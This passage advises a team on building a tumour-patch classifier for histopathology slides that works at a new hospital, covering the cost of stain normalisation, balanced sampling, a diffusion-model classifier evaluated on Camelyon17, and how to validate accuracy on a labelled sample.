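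The same rotation can show whether stain normalisation improves results. Normalisation takes 22 minutes per slide, so a laboratory that scans 200 slides a day would need 73 hours of computing for each day's work, which is worthwhile only if the gain is clear.

Since pretraining doesn't correct bias in the target data, the team should also draw equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches from each hospital.

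Generated images would come late in the plan, because no study here compares them with stain augmentation on tissue. Li and colleagues do offer a different use for a generative model. They train a diffusion model to remove noise from images of each class, then assign a new image x to the class y with the smallest average error

E‖ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε‖²,

where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the added noise ε. All the models they compared started from random weights. The method reached 90.8% at Camelyon17's new hospital, against 78.3% for ordinary training, without any knowledge of stains. Training took two to three days on one GPU. But each patch requires many passes through the network for every class, and the accuracy is still below that of a fine-tuned CLIP model.

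Before using the classifier, the team should label a random sample from the fourth hospital. If the sample has 400 patches, each from a different patient, a measured accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 2 points. The margin is much wider if the patches come from only ten patients, because patches from one patient share the same stain, scanner and tumour. If accuracy is too low, the team can use part of the sample to tune the settings or continue fine-tuning, and keep the rest for a final test.
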